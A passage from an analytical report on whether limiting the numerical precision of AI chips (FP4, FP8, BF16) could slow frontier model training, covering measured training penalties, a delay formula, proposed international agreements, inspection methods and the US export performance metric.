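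Castro and colleagues estimated an eff_N of 0.64 and an eff_D of 0.94 for Quartet, using FP8 as the reference. This gives a penalty of 1.66. On a chip that runs FP4 exactly twice as fast as FP8, Quartet would still finish sooner. The same figures also show what happens if only one pass uses FP4:

| Forward pass | Backward pass | Speed gain over FP8 | Penalty | Training time (FP8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
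| FP8 | FP8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FP4 | FP8 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| FP8 | FP4 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| FP4 | FP4 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

For training alone, the best choice is an FP8 forward pass with an FP4 backward pass. A developer with FP4-only chips could not use this combination and would need about 17% more time.

Castro and colleagues judge the FP4 forward pass more favourably because they also count the cost of serving the model. At the same serving cost, an FP4 model can have twice as many parameters as an FP8 model. Training in FP4 is also twice as fast, so the larger model can train on just as many tokens in the same time. Its effective parameters rise by 28% (2 × 0.64 = 1.28) and its effective data falls by 6%. This trade benefits models that train on a lot of text for their size. Castro and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, FP4 might have been the best format for models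 like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The two efficiencies were fitted on models with only 30 million parameters. The method remained stable in a run with 7 billion parameters, but the penalty was not measured at that size.

In the small models, the critical data size, the point at which more data stops helping, seems to depend on the training method as well as the format. With Quartet, the loss fell from 3.244 to 3.205 when the training text doubled from 200 to 400 tokens per parameter. An older FP4 method, run on the same model, had a higher loss at 50 tokens per parameter than at 25.

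Other work has also lowered the estimated optimum. *QuEST* (2025) improved rounding in the forward pass and found that, for the same resources, 4 bits gave better results than any higher-precision format and slightly better results than 3 bits. Although the original estimates have been revised, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the idea of an effective parameter count to describe models whose weights have very few bits.

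### The predictions against larger runs

The most direct measurement of a penalty in a larger model comes from NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in each of BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Both FP4 versions kept about 15% of the model in BF16. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. When NVIDIA trained the MXFP4 version on more text, it took 1.36 trillion tokens to match the loss that NVFP4 had reached with one trillion. That is 36% more text, although the two formats use almost the same number of bits per value.

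This result also gives a rough way to convert loss into computation, since 36% more tokens closed a gap of one percentage point. If each further point required the same factor, NVFP4 would need 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.6 times as many tokens as BF16, and MXFP4 would need 1.36^2.5 ≈ 2.2 times as many. The true factors are probably somewhat higher if a developer only adds tokens, because each additional token helps less than the one before. Enlarging the model as well would reduce the extra computation needed.

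Both estimates are far below the factor of 3.7 that Kumar and colleagues' law implies for 4 bits. The law also seems to overstate the penalty at 8 bits. Its factor of about 1.4 would correspond to a loss gap of more than 1%, but DeepSeek measured a gap of less than 0.25% in its FP8 tests. Block scaling and better rounding probably explain much of the difference, since Kumar and colleagues chose to leave such details out of their law.

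The warning about formats below 4 bits still applies. None of the large pretraining runs described so far used fewer than 4 bits, and the small advantage of 4 bits over 3 in *QuEST* suggests that the gains from lowering precision run out around 4 bits. Whether 4 bits are better than 8 in practice depends on how much faster FP4 training actually is.

### Peak speed and measured speed

NVIDIA rates the matrix units of its GB200 chip at four times the BF16 speed in FP4. A whole training run cannot speed up that much, because part of the work stays in BF16. In the earlier example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, linear layers account for 86% of the arithmetic. If they run four times as fast and everything else stays the same, training speeds up by a factor of

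1 / (0.86/4 + 0.14) ≈ 2.8

If 15% of the linear layers also stay in BF16, the factor falls to 2.2. On a GB300, with a rated ratio of six, the two factors would be 3.5 and 2.6.

Measured gains are lower still. Castro and colleagues timed the linear layers of a transformer block on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, and found that Quartet ran up to 2.6 times as fast as BF16 and 1.8 times as fast as FP8. At 1.8 times the speed of FP8, a penalty of 1.66 leaves a saving of only 8%. The test left out attention products, the optimizer and communication between chips. The speedups over BF16 described earlier, which were for complete training steps on NVIDIA's data-centre chips, ranged from less than 1.5 to about 2.

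The techniques that keep FP4 training stable cause some of the lost speed. Hu and colleagues, at the British chip company Graphcore, compared how much extra work each technique needs for a tensor of n numbers. They also asked whether software can fuse each technique with rounding, so that the chip does both while the numbers are in its fast local memory.

| Technique | Extra arithmetic grows with | Extra memory grows with | Can be fused |
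|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rounding | n | none | yes |
| One scale for the whole tensor | n | a single number | yes |
| Hadamard transform in groups of l | n × log l | none | yes |
| Smoothed gradient of the rounding step | n × 5 log g (g = values in the format) | n | no |
| Splitting off a simpler matrix of rank r | n × r | r² | no |

A Hadamard transform needs little arithmetic. Each number in a group of 16 goes through four rounds of additions, compared with thousands of multiplications in the layer itself. Moving data to and from the chip's main memory matters more, which is why fusing is so useful. Hu and colleagues scored each combination of techniques by dividing its improvement in loss by a measure of its overhead. Only the three techniques that can be fused and the choice of optimizer consistently improved loss enough to justify their overhead. They tested in simulation, on language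 models of up to a billion parameters, and caution that FP4 training may behave differently at other scales.

A technique can slow the chip down and still save time overall. NVFP4 needs the largest value in the whole tensor before it can set its block scales, so NVIDIA's method reads the tensor from memory twice, once to find that value and once to scale the numbers. MXFP4 needs only the largest value in each block. In Hu's tests on GB200 chips, his fastest MXFP4 program processed 17% more tokens per second than his program for standard NVFP4. That speedup would not make up for the 36% more tokens that MXFP4 needed in NVIDIA's experiment.

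Hu's results also show how much leaving out a technique can raise the loss. His fastest MXFP4 version had no Hadamard transform and finished with a loss 6.53% above BF16's. Adding the transform cut the gap to 2.11% and lowered the speed by less than 2%.

NVIDIA's conversion rate of 36% more tokens per percentage point makes it possible to estimate whether the FP4 versions would reach the same loss sooner than BF16:

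| Version of Hu's 8-billion-parameter model | Speed gain over BF16 | Loss above BF16 | Estimated penalty | Estimated time for equal loss (BF16 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| NVFP4 in all blocks | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| MXFP4 in all blocks, with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

On these estimates, FP4 training takes about as long as BF16 training. They are very uncertain because the conversion rate comes from a different model and Hu ran each version only once. On a separate set of texts, his MXFP4 version with the transform even had a 0.3% lower loss than BF16.

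The comparison with FP8 matters more for a precision limit because many developers already train in FP8. In the Apertus and *MOSS* tests, FP8 ran 26% and 34% faster than BF16, respectively. If its loss gap is about 0.25%, as in DeepSeek's tests, FP8 reaches a given loss in 80% to 86% of the BF16 time. Developers forced to use FP4 in all blocks would then need roughly 10% to 30% more time than with FP8. Kumar and colleagues' law implies about 26% more. The law's penalties were too high for both formats, but real FP4 speedups are also smaller than it assumes, so 8 bits may still be slightly better than 4 for training on current chips.

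These estimates leave out the penalty for replacing the BF16 arithmetic that all of Hu's versions kept, for example in the output layer. They also measure only loss, and Lu and Zhang's experiments suggest that loss understates the harm from FP4.

### How quickly new formats spread

Penalties fall as researchers and chip makers gain experience with a format. The table shows how long this has taken so far. The hardware dates for FP16, FP8 and FP4 come from Hu and colleagues.

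| Format | Early training results | First hardware | Large runs and common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | by 2018 | 2016 | many successful 16-bit studies by 2019 |
| BF16 | 2019 tests on several kinds of network | 2017 (Google's TPUv2) | used for leading models such as Llama 3 in 2024 |
| FP8 | 2018 and 2019 | 2022 | Inflection-2 in 2023, DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, an ordinary option by 2025 |
| FP4 | before 2023, on image networks | 2025 | NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model in 2025, Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026 |

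FP8 took about four years to go from early research to widely available chips, another year to be used in a large training run, and about two more to become common. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues described a widespread effort to move pretraining to FP8 that was still under way. A year later, NVIDIA called FP8 training "widely adopted".

The first large FP4 training run came in the same year as the hardware, a shorter gap than for FP8. If FP4 follows the same path as FP8 from there, it will become common around 2028. This estimate extrapolates from a single precedent, and so far only NVIDIA has reported large FP4 runs.

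Developers adopted low-precision formats to save money while they could still fall back on higher-precision ones. Under a precision limit, those who wanted to train models would have no other option, so they would have more reason to work on the remaining problems with low-precision training.

### The delay formula

A penalty can be turned into a delay if the computation available for the largest runs grows steadily. Suppose it grows by a factor g each year. A developer who needs p times as much computation can afford the same model after t years, when g^t = p. Therefore

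t = ln p / ln g

The penalty here must be the net penalty, p/s as defined earlier, because a faster format offsets part of the extra work. If it is 1 or less, the limit causes no delay.

Two growth rates serve as examples, and both are assumptions. The first is a factor of 5 a year, which means that computation doubles about every five months. This is consistent with Castro and colleagues, who cite a study of training costs and say that the computation for a frontier model has been doubling every few months. The second is a factor of 3 a year, which applies if an agreement has capped the number of chips and only better algorithms reduce the computation a given model needs. That progress could slow down if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

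| Net penalty | What it might represent | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | MXFP4 compared with NVFP4, and slightly more than the estimated cost of moving from FP8 to FP4 | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.66 | Quartet compared with FP8, if FP4 were no faster | 3.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 | every multiplication emulated with four shorter ones | 10 months | 15 months |

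With a penalty of 1.36 and fivefold annual growth, a limit would delay frontier training by ln 1.36 / ln 5 = 0.31 / 1.61 = 0.19 years, or 2.3 months.

A fixed penalty delays each new level of capability by the same amount of time but does not stop progress. The delay is longer when growth is slower. If growth slowed to a factor of 2 a year, a penalty of 1.36 would delay progress by 5 months and a penalty of 4 would delay it by two years. If hardware improved by a factor of 5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the combined growth would be a factor of 15 a year, and even a fourfold penalty would delay progress by only 6 months.

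The formula also assumes that the developer waits until more computation is available. Starting immediately and training for longer may be quicker. With a net penalty of 4, DeepSeek-V3's two-month pretraining run would have taken about eight months on the same number of chips, a delay of about six months. A developer with spare chips could shorten the delay further by using them.

The least realistic assumption is that the penalty stays fixed. When Castro and colleagues tested the strongest earlier 4-bit method on their 30-million-parameter model, they estimated an eff_N of 0.50 and an eff_D of 0.15, a penalty of about 13, compared with 1.66 for Quartet. The earlier method dates from 2023 at the latest and Quartet from 2025. With fivefold growth and no credit for speed, the earlier figure would have implied a delay of 19 months, and Quartet would have cut it to less than 4 months. The models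 were tiny and the researchers were testing their own method against a rival, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to large runs.

A falling penalty is easy to add to the formula. If the penalty shrinks by a factor h each year, the delay becomes

t = ln p / (ln g + ln h)

With a starting penalty of 4, threefold annual growth and a penalty that halves every year, the delay is ln 4 / (ln 3 + ln 2) = 0.77 years, or about 9 months, compared with 15 months if the penalty stayed constant. A limit could remain effective for longer only if its designers found a part of training where the penalty was large and software could not easily reduce it.

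## Writing a precision limit and checking it

A precision limit needs a rule that chip makers can follow and inspectors can check. The most detailed draft AI agreements give number formats a minor role. They mostly use these formats to tell AI from other computing, and rely on other methods to tell training from inference.

### Precision in proposed agreements

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate how feasible many ways of checking an agreement would be if well-funded governments tried to cheat. They give a "Low" rating to observing which number formats a chip uses to infer whether it is training or serving, because developers already train in short formats. They cite Inflection AI's FP8 run as an example. The rating is about monitoring, so it isn't evidence of how well a chip without the longer formats would train.

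Scher and Thiergart rate the manufacture of inference-only chips "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to four years to develop. They give Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as examples of chips designed mainly for inference. They warn that makers would have to design the chips to be especially inefficient at training, not just efficient at inference, and that governments would put substantial effort into overcoming whatever obstacle the makers chose.

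Precision could still be one measurement in a broader check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector briefly read a data centre's code, confirm that the chips are running an approved model, and record their power use, network traffic and number formats. Later readings that differed from this baseline would prompt another look at the code. If an operator switched from serving a model to training one in the same format, the precision reading would not change, so the check would depend on power use and network traffic.

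*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that precision could help distinguish AI from other work. AI chips contain performance counters that can record how many operations a chip carries out in each number format. Short formats are common in AI, while most scientific computing uses longer ones. Heim and colleagues expect a customer could evade this check at moderate cost, for example by representing numbers in a non-standard way. Cloud companies also rarely collect such detailed data about individual customers, and collecting it would be difficult when a customer rents a whole machine and controls all its software.

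A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Article VII would let inspectors restrict how chips operate. It lists limits on numerical precision as a way to tell AI from non-AI work, and limits on connections between chips, memory bandwidth and operations per second as ways to tell inference from training. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

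Scher and colleagues also take low-precision training for granted in their cost estimates, which assume that developers train in FP8 on NVIDIA's B200.

Few other proposals mention precision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only two of which would restrict speed or precision. Aaron Scher is an author of both of those proposals. The comparison puts speed and precision in one category, so fewer than two may restrict precision. Five of the eight would limit the connections between chips.

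### Number formats on current chips

NVIDIA's recent chips show that a manufacturer can slow down one format drastically while keeping others fast. Uchino and colleagues list the rated speeds, which are given here in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| INT8 | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |
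| BF16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP32 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| FP64 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |

FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on the B200, about six times as fast on the B300 and almost nine times as fast on Rubin. INT8 became 30 times slower between the B200 and the B300, and on Rubin it runs at less than 1% of the speed of FP4. A rule that allowed only INT8 would therefore make NVIDIA's newer chips nearly useless for serving as well as for training.

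Other makers support INT8 and FP8 differently. AMD's MI355X and its earlier data-centre chips run INT8 and FP8 at similar speeds. Google rates its TPU v6e at 1,836 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 918 trillion in FP8. Intel's documentation for the neural processor in its Core Ultra 200H and 200U laptop chips lists INT8 and FP16 for inference but not FP8. A rule that allowed only FP8 would exclude this processor, although Intel sells it for inference.

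The speeds also explain why a precision rule suits the purpose in *Article VII* better than it suits a ban on training. An agreement might, for example, let a supercomputer centre keep its chips for weather forecasting, but only if they computed in FP32 and FP64. On a B200, FP32 runs at a thirtieth of the speed of BF16 and less than a hundredth of the speed of FP4, so removing the short formats would slow training far more than removing the long ones.

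Emulation complicates this use too. The Ozaki schemes compute FP64 results from many 8-bit multiplications, so a performance counter would record a physics simulation as 8-bit work, as it would an AI workload. Scientists have more reason to use such schemes on a chip like the B300, which has very little native FP64 throughput.

### Training on hardware sold for inference

Two projects in 2026 trained models on Apple's Neural Engine, a processor in Apple's phones, tablets and computers that is designed to run finished models. Apple's public software does not support training on it. Because the Neural Engine multiplies in FP16, these projects tested whether missing software and awkward hardware can prevent training, not whether low precision can.

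In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) trained a language model with 110 million parameters on simple stories, using the Neural Engine in an Apple M4 Max. He relied on private programming interfaces that other developers had reverse-engineered. The main obstacle was that compiling a model for the Neural Engine fixes the model's weights. Training changes the weights at every step, so each step required recompiling 60 small programs. Recompiling took 4.2 seconds per step, or 84% of the total time, and the compiler stopped working after about 119 compilations unless the software restarted.

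Kumaresan bypassed the compiler by unloading the programs, replacing the weight files on disk and loading the programs again. This took about half a second and made training 3.8 times as fast, so 1,000 steps took 22 minutes. The Neural Engine ran the forward pass and computed the activation gradients, while the CPU computed the weight gradients and updated the weights.

In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) avoided the problem by treating the weights as an input, like the data, instead of a fixed part of the program. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and ran the optimizer on the Neural Engine too. The network reached 90.8% accuracy after 300 steps on an M1 and 90.7% on the much newer M5. Training was no faster than on the CPU or GPU, because starting each job took longer than the arithmetic.

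Bryngelson's solution points to a general difficulty in designing inference-only chips. A chip that cannot change its weights might still allow training, because attention multiplies activations by other activations. To serve transformers, the chip must therefore be able to multiply two inputs that both change as it runs, and software could supply the weights as one of them.

The results show that missing software is a weak barrier, since each project has a single author who worked without the manufacturer's support, and a government would have many more engineers. But both models were tiny, so the results don't show that anyone could train a frontier model on such processors.

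Data-centre hardware provides similar evidence. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 blog post by Rand about using Amazon's Inferentia for training, and conclude that some inference chips could probably be repurposed without much effort. They think others may already be unsuitable for training because they carry out operations in an inflexible order. That obstacle would come from the chip's layout, not its number formats.

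### Limiting the inputs to the multipliers

The simplest precision limit would ban matrix units that accept inputs longer than 8 bits, or longer than 4. An 8-bit limit would do little harm to serving, because developers already serve many models in FP8 or INT8. A 4-bit limit would do more harm, because rounding a finished BF16 model to FP4 lowers its quality, and developers would also need another way to compute attention.

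Developers who wanted to train on FP4-only chips would need a substitute for the BF16 layers that current recipes keep. They could build BF16 multiplication out of FP4 multiplications, using the same method of splitting numbers as with INT8. FP4 can represent every whole number from −4 to 4, which is enough for the digits of a number in base 8. For example, the BF16 significand 181 becomes the digits 3, −1 and −3:

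3 × 64 − 1 × 8 − 3 = 181

Multiplying two such numbers takes 3 × 3 = 9 FP4 multiplications, or 6 if the software leaves out the least significant ones. At rated speeds, nine FP4 multiplications would take 2.25 times as long as one native BF16 multiplication on a B200. On Rubin, the two would take about the same time. But many blocks would need a fourth digit to hold both large and small values, which would raise the count to 16 multiplications and the time on Rubin to about 1.8 times that of native BF16. Splitting and recombining the numbers would add to these times. As FP4 becomes faster relative to BF16, a developer loses less from a ban on BF16.

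Inspectors could check this rule by timing large matrix multiplications in every format. A fast BF16 result would reveal a violation, but a slow one would be weaker evidence that the chip complies, because the maker might have switched off a BF16 unit in firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and could switch it back on later.

To rule this out, inspectors would need the design files and some assurance that the factory had used them. They could open a random sample of chips, examine the circuits under a microscope and compare them with the design. In principle, they should be able to tell a BF16 multiplier from an FP4 multiplier, because the first combines two 8-bit significands, which takes 64 one-bit products, while the second combines two 2-bit significands, which takes four.

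Chips made with the same set of masks have the same circuits, so checking a small sample could be enough for a whole production run. If the maker secretly mixed in a different design, the sample would need to be larger. When 1% of the chips are different, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one. Scher and Thiergart also propose inspectors, cameras and staff interviews at chip factories to confirm that makers build in the features an agreement requires.

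Chip designers are likely to object to sharing their design files, which contain valuable secrets. Even with the files, inspectors would have to judge whether extra wiring between short multipliers could make them work together as a longer one.

### Narrowing the accumulators

A second possible rule would allow only narrow accumulators. This would hurt serving as well as training, because the forward pass also sums thousands of products. Two large INT8 products could fill a 16-bit accumulator. Software would have to move sums out of the accumulator constantly or use smaller numbers, which would lower accuracy.

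DeepSeek has already trained on chips with narrow accumulators by moving partial sums to the general-purpose cores. Narrow accumulators would hinder emulation more, because it needs exact sums. In the FP8 method of Uchino and colleagues, each input is a whole number of at most 16, so each product is at most 256. An FP32 accumulator represents every whole number up to 2^24, so it can add 2^24 / 2^8 = 65,536 products without rounding. A register with 14 significant bits, as on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, can add only 2^14 / 2^8 = 64. The software would have to empty the register after every 64 products, which would slow emulation but not prevent it.

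Inspectors could measure the width of an accumulator without design files. Bryngelson did this on the Neural Engine, which Apple barely documents, by adding up 16,000 ones. Above 2,048, neighbouring FP16 values are 2 apart, so a running total in FP16 would stop growing at about 2,000. The engine returned exactly 16,000, which showed that its accumulator is wider than FP16.

Such measurements are more reliable than a manufacturer's description. Bryngelson found that Apple's compiler accepts FP32 and BF16 as labels even though the hardware does not compute in either format. Kumaresan reports that Apple advertises 38 trillion INT8 operations per second, but the engine converts INT8 to FP16 and reaches only about 19 trillion. Bryngelson, who measured other chips in the family, describes INT8 as doubling arithmetic speed. Because careful investigators can disagree about a format even on a widely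 sold processor, inspectors would need agreed tests and the maker's cooperation.

A measurement shows only what a chip does in the mode that inspectors test. A maker could build a wide accumulator and have the firmware discard some of its digits until after the inspection. As with the multipliers, inspectors would need to examine the circuits to rule this out.

### Removing the general-purpose high-precision units

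A stricter rule would also remove the FP32 and BF16 units outside the matrix multipliers. Serving models would still need normalization, softmax and scale factors. Integer arithmetic would make these steps slow, and fixed circuits built for them might not suit future models.

The rule would block training only if it also covered the host CPUs, which can update the weights in FP32. Inspectors could confirm with benchmarks and die samples that a chip has no FP32 units, but every data centre also contains ordinary processors that have them. The agreement would then have to restrict what those processors do, which requires monitoring software or network traffic. A physical limit is appealing in large part because it avoids such monitoring.

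Inspectors could instead look for the weight update itself. Heim and colleagues point out that training, unlike inference, has to change the weights in a chip's memory. They expect this to be difficult to disguise without making training much slower, but cloud companies cannot currently observe it. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea "Medium" and estimate that it would take less than three years to develop, although they say it is unclear how to do it or how reliable it would be. This check would work the same way in FP4 as in FP32, so it avoids the main weakness of using precision as a signal.

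### Removing stochastic rounding

Of the four rules, a ban on stochastic-rounding instructions would interfere least with serving models, because the forward pass works better without stochastic rounding. Inspectors could search the design files, firmware and compiler for the instruction. They could also have the chip round the same number to FP4 a few thousand times and see whether the result varies.

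The rule would also do the least to prevent training, because software can replace the instruction with ordinary integer operations. Banning those operations would make the chip unusable. Serving a model also requires random numbers, since most chatbots choose each new token partly at random.

### The US export metric

The United States already has a rule that takes number formats into account, although its purpose is to limit how powerful exported chips are. The 2023 version gives each chip a total processing performance (TPP) score, which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the inputs. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall under the strictest controls.

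Applied to the rated speeds above, the formula gives these scores:

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 140,000 |
| FP8 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 140,000 |
| INT8 | 36,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| BF16 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
| FP32 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,160 |

On the B200, halving the bit length of the inputs doubles the speed, so every format from BF16 down to FP4 gives the same score. If NVIDIA removed BF16 from the B200 and kept FP4, the score would still be 36,000. A maker therefore could not get around the export rule by selling a precision-limited chip as a less powerful one. Makers also get no credit under the metric for removing long formats, since taking BF16 out of Rubin would leave its score at 140,000.

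For a fixed score, the formula allows more operations per second in shorter formats. A chip scoring just below 4,800 could perform almost 300 trillion operations per second in BF16 or almost 1,200 trillion in FP4. If FP4 training needs 1.6 times as many operations to reach the same loss, the FP4 chip's speed would be equivalent to 1,200 / 1.6 = 750 trillion BF16 operations per second, 2.5 times that of the BF16 chip. This assumes that both chips reach their rated speeds in training. Measured gains from FP4 are much smaller, so the gap would be narrower today, but better software would widen it.

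The formula has the opposite effect when a chip emulates higher precision. An INT8 chip just below the threshold performs almost 600 trillion operations per second. If it needs three or four INT8 operations to emulate each BF16 operation, it can perform 150 to 200 trillion BF16 operations per second, less than the 300 trillion allowed to a native BF16 chip.

The formula depends only on the inputs to the multipliers, so a chip with narrow accumulators and no stochastic rounding would score the same as one with wide accumulators and stochastic rounding. An agreement could use the same calculation to define a precision limit, for example by capping speed separately for each input length, but it would need additional tests for the rest of the chip.

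### The case for a physical limit

The best argument for a precision limit is that it can be built into the chip. A limit on network connections works only while inspectors can watch the equipment, and a firmware limit lasts only until someone replaces the firmware. A chip that lacks the circuits for efficient training would still lack them in a secret data centre or after a government left the agreement. The chip's operator would also not have to show inspectors any code or model weights.

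This matters because secret data centres may be the hardest problem for an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, known facilities can still be monitored but hidden ones can no longer be found. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide but could trace only 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

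A precision penalty could also multiply the effect of other limits. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry the text a model reads and writes, but not the gradients needed to train one model across many pods. They rate the proposal's feasibility "High", though it may rule out serving models that process images or video.

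In Hu's tests on GB200 chips, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at up to 37,900 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per parameter per token, this is about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips could perform about 7.3 × 10^24 operations in a year, slightly more than NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in 50 days. A further restriction that made training four times slower would extend the time to reach the limit to 200 days and reduce the yearly total to about 1.8 × 10^24.

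The weak point of this argument is the fourfold penalty. Hu's speed comes from training in FP4, so limiting the multipliers to FP4 would slow only the parts that still used longer formats. Developers who moved from FP8 to FP4 would probably need 10% to 30% more time. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments could easily afford to spend 20% more on training in order to hide it. A penalty of 30% would extend the 50 days to 65.

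The penalties might not multiply fully either, because developers can use short formats to send gradients between chips, which reduces the traffic that a bandwidth limit is supposed to block. Scher and Thiergart already consider advances in training across distant data centres a threat to bandwidth limits.

A physical limit would also apply only to new chips. The millions of AI chips already in use support higher-precision formats, and an agreement would have to monitor, modify or destroy them. That would take inspectors and a way to find hidden chips, which a physical limit might otherwise make unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that makers would need up to four years to develop inference-only chips. The stock of ordinary chips would keep growing during that time unless the agreement also stopped their production.

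A maker could also limit the chip physically by reducing the number of multipliers instead of the length of their inputs. To write one token for one user, a chip reads each of the model's active weights from memory once and performs two operations with it. An FP4 weight is half a byte, and a B200 reads 7.7 trillion bytes per second, so it can read about 15 trillion weights per second. Processing them takes 31 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the chip's rated FP4 speed. Leaving aside the memory traffic for attention, the chip could write for about 290 users at once before the multipliers became the bottleneck.

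With a tenth of the multipliers, the chip could still generate answers for about 29 users at once at the same speed, while the matrix multiplications in training would take ten times as long. Serving would also become more expensive, because operators save money by handling many users at once and reading a long prompt takes far more arithmetic per byte of memory traffic than writing an answer. Developers could partly compensate by using more chips, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of chips. But better rounding methods, which have quickly reduced the penalty for low precision, would not restore the missing multipliers.
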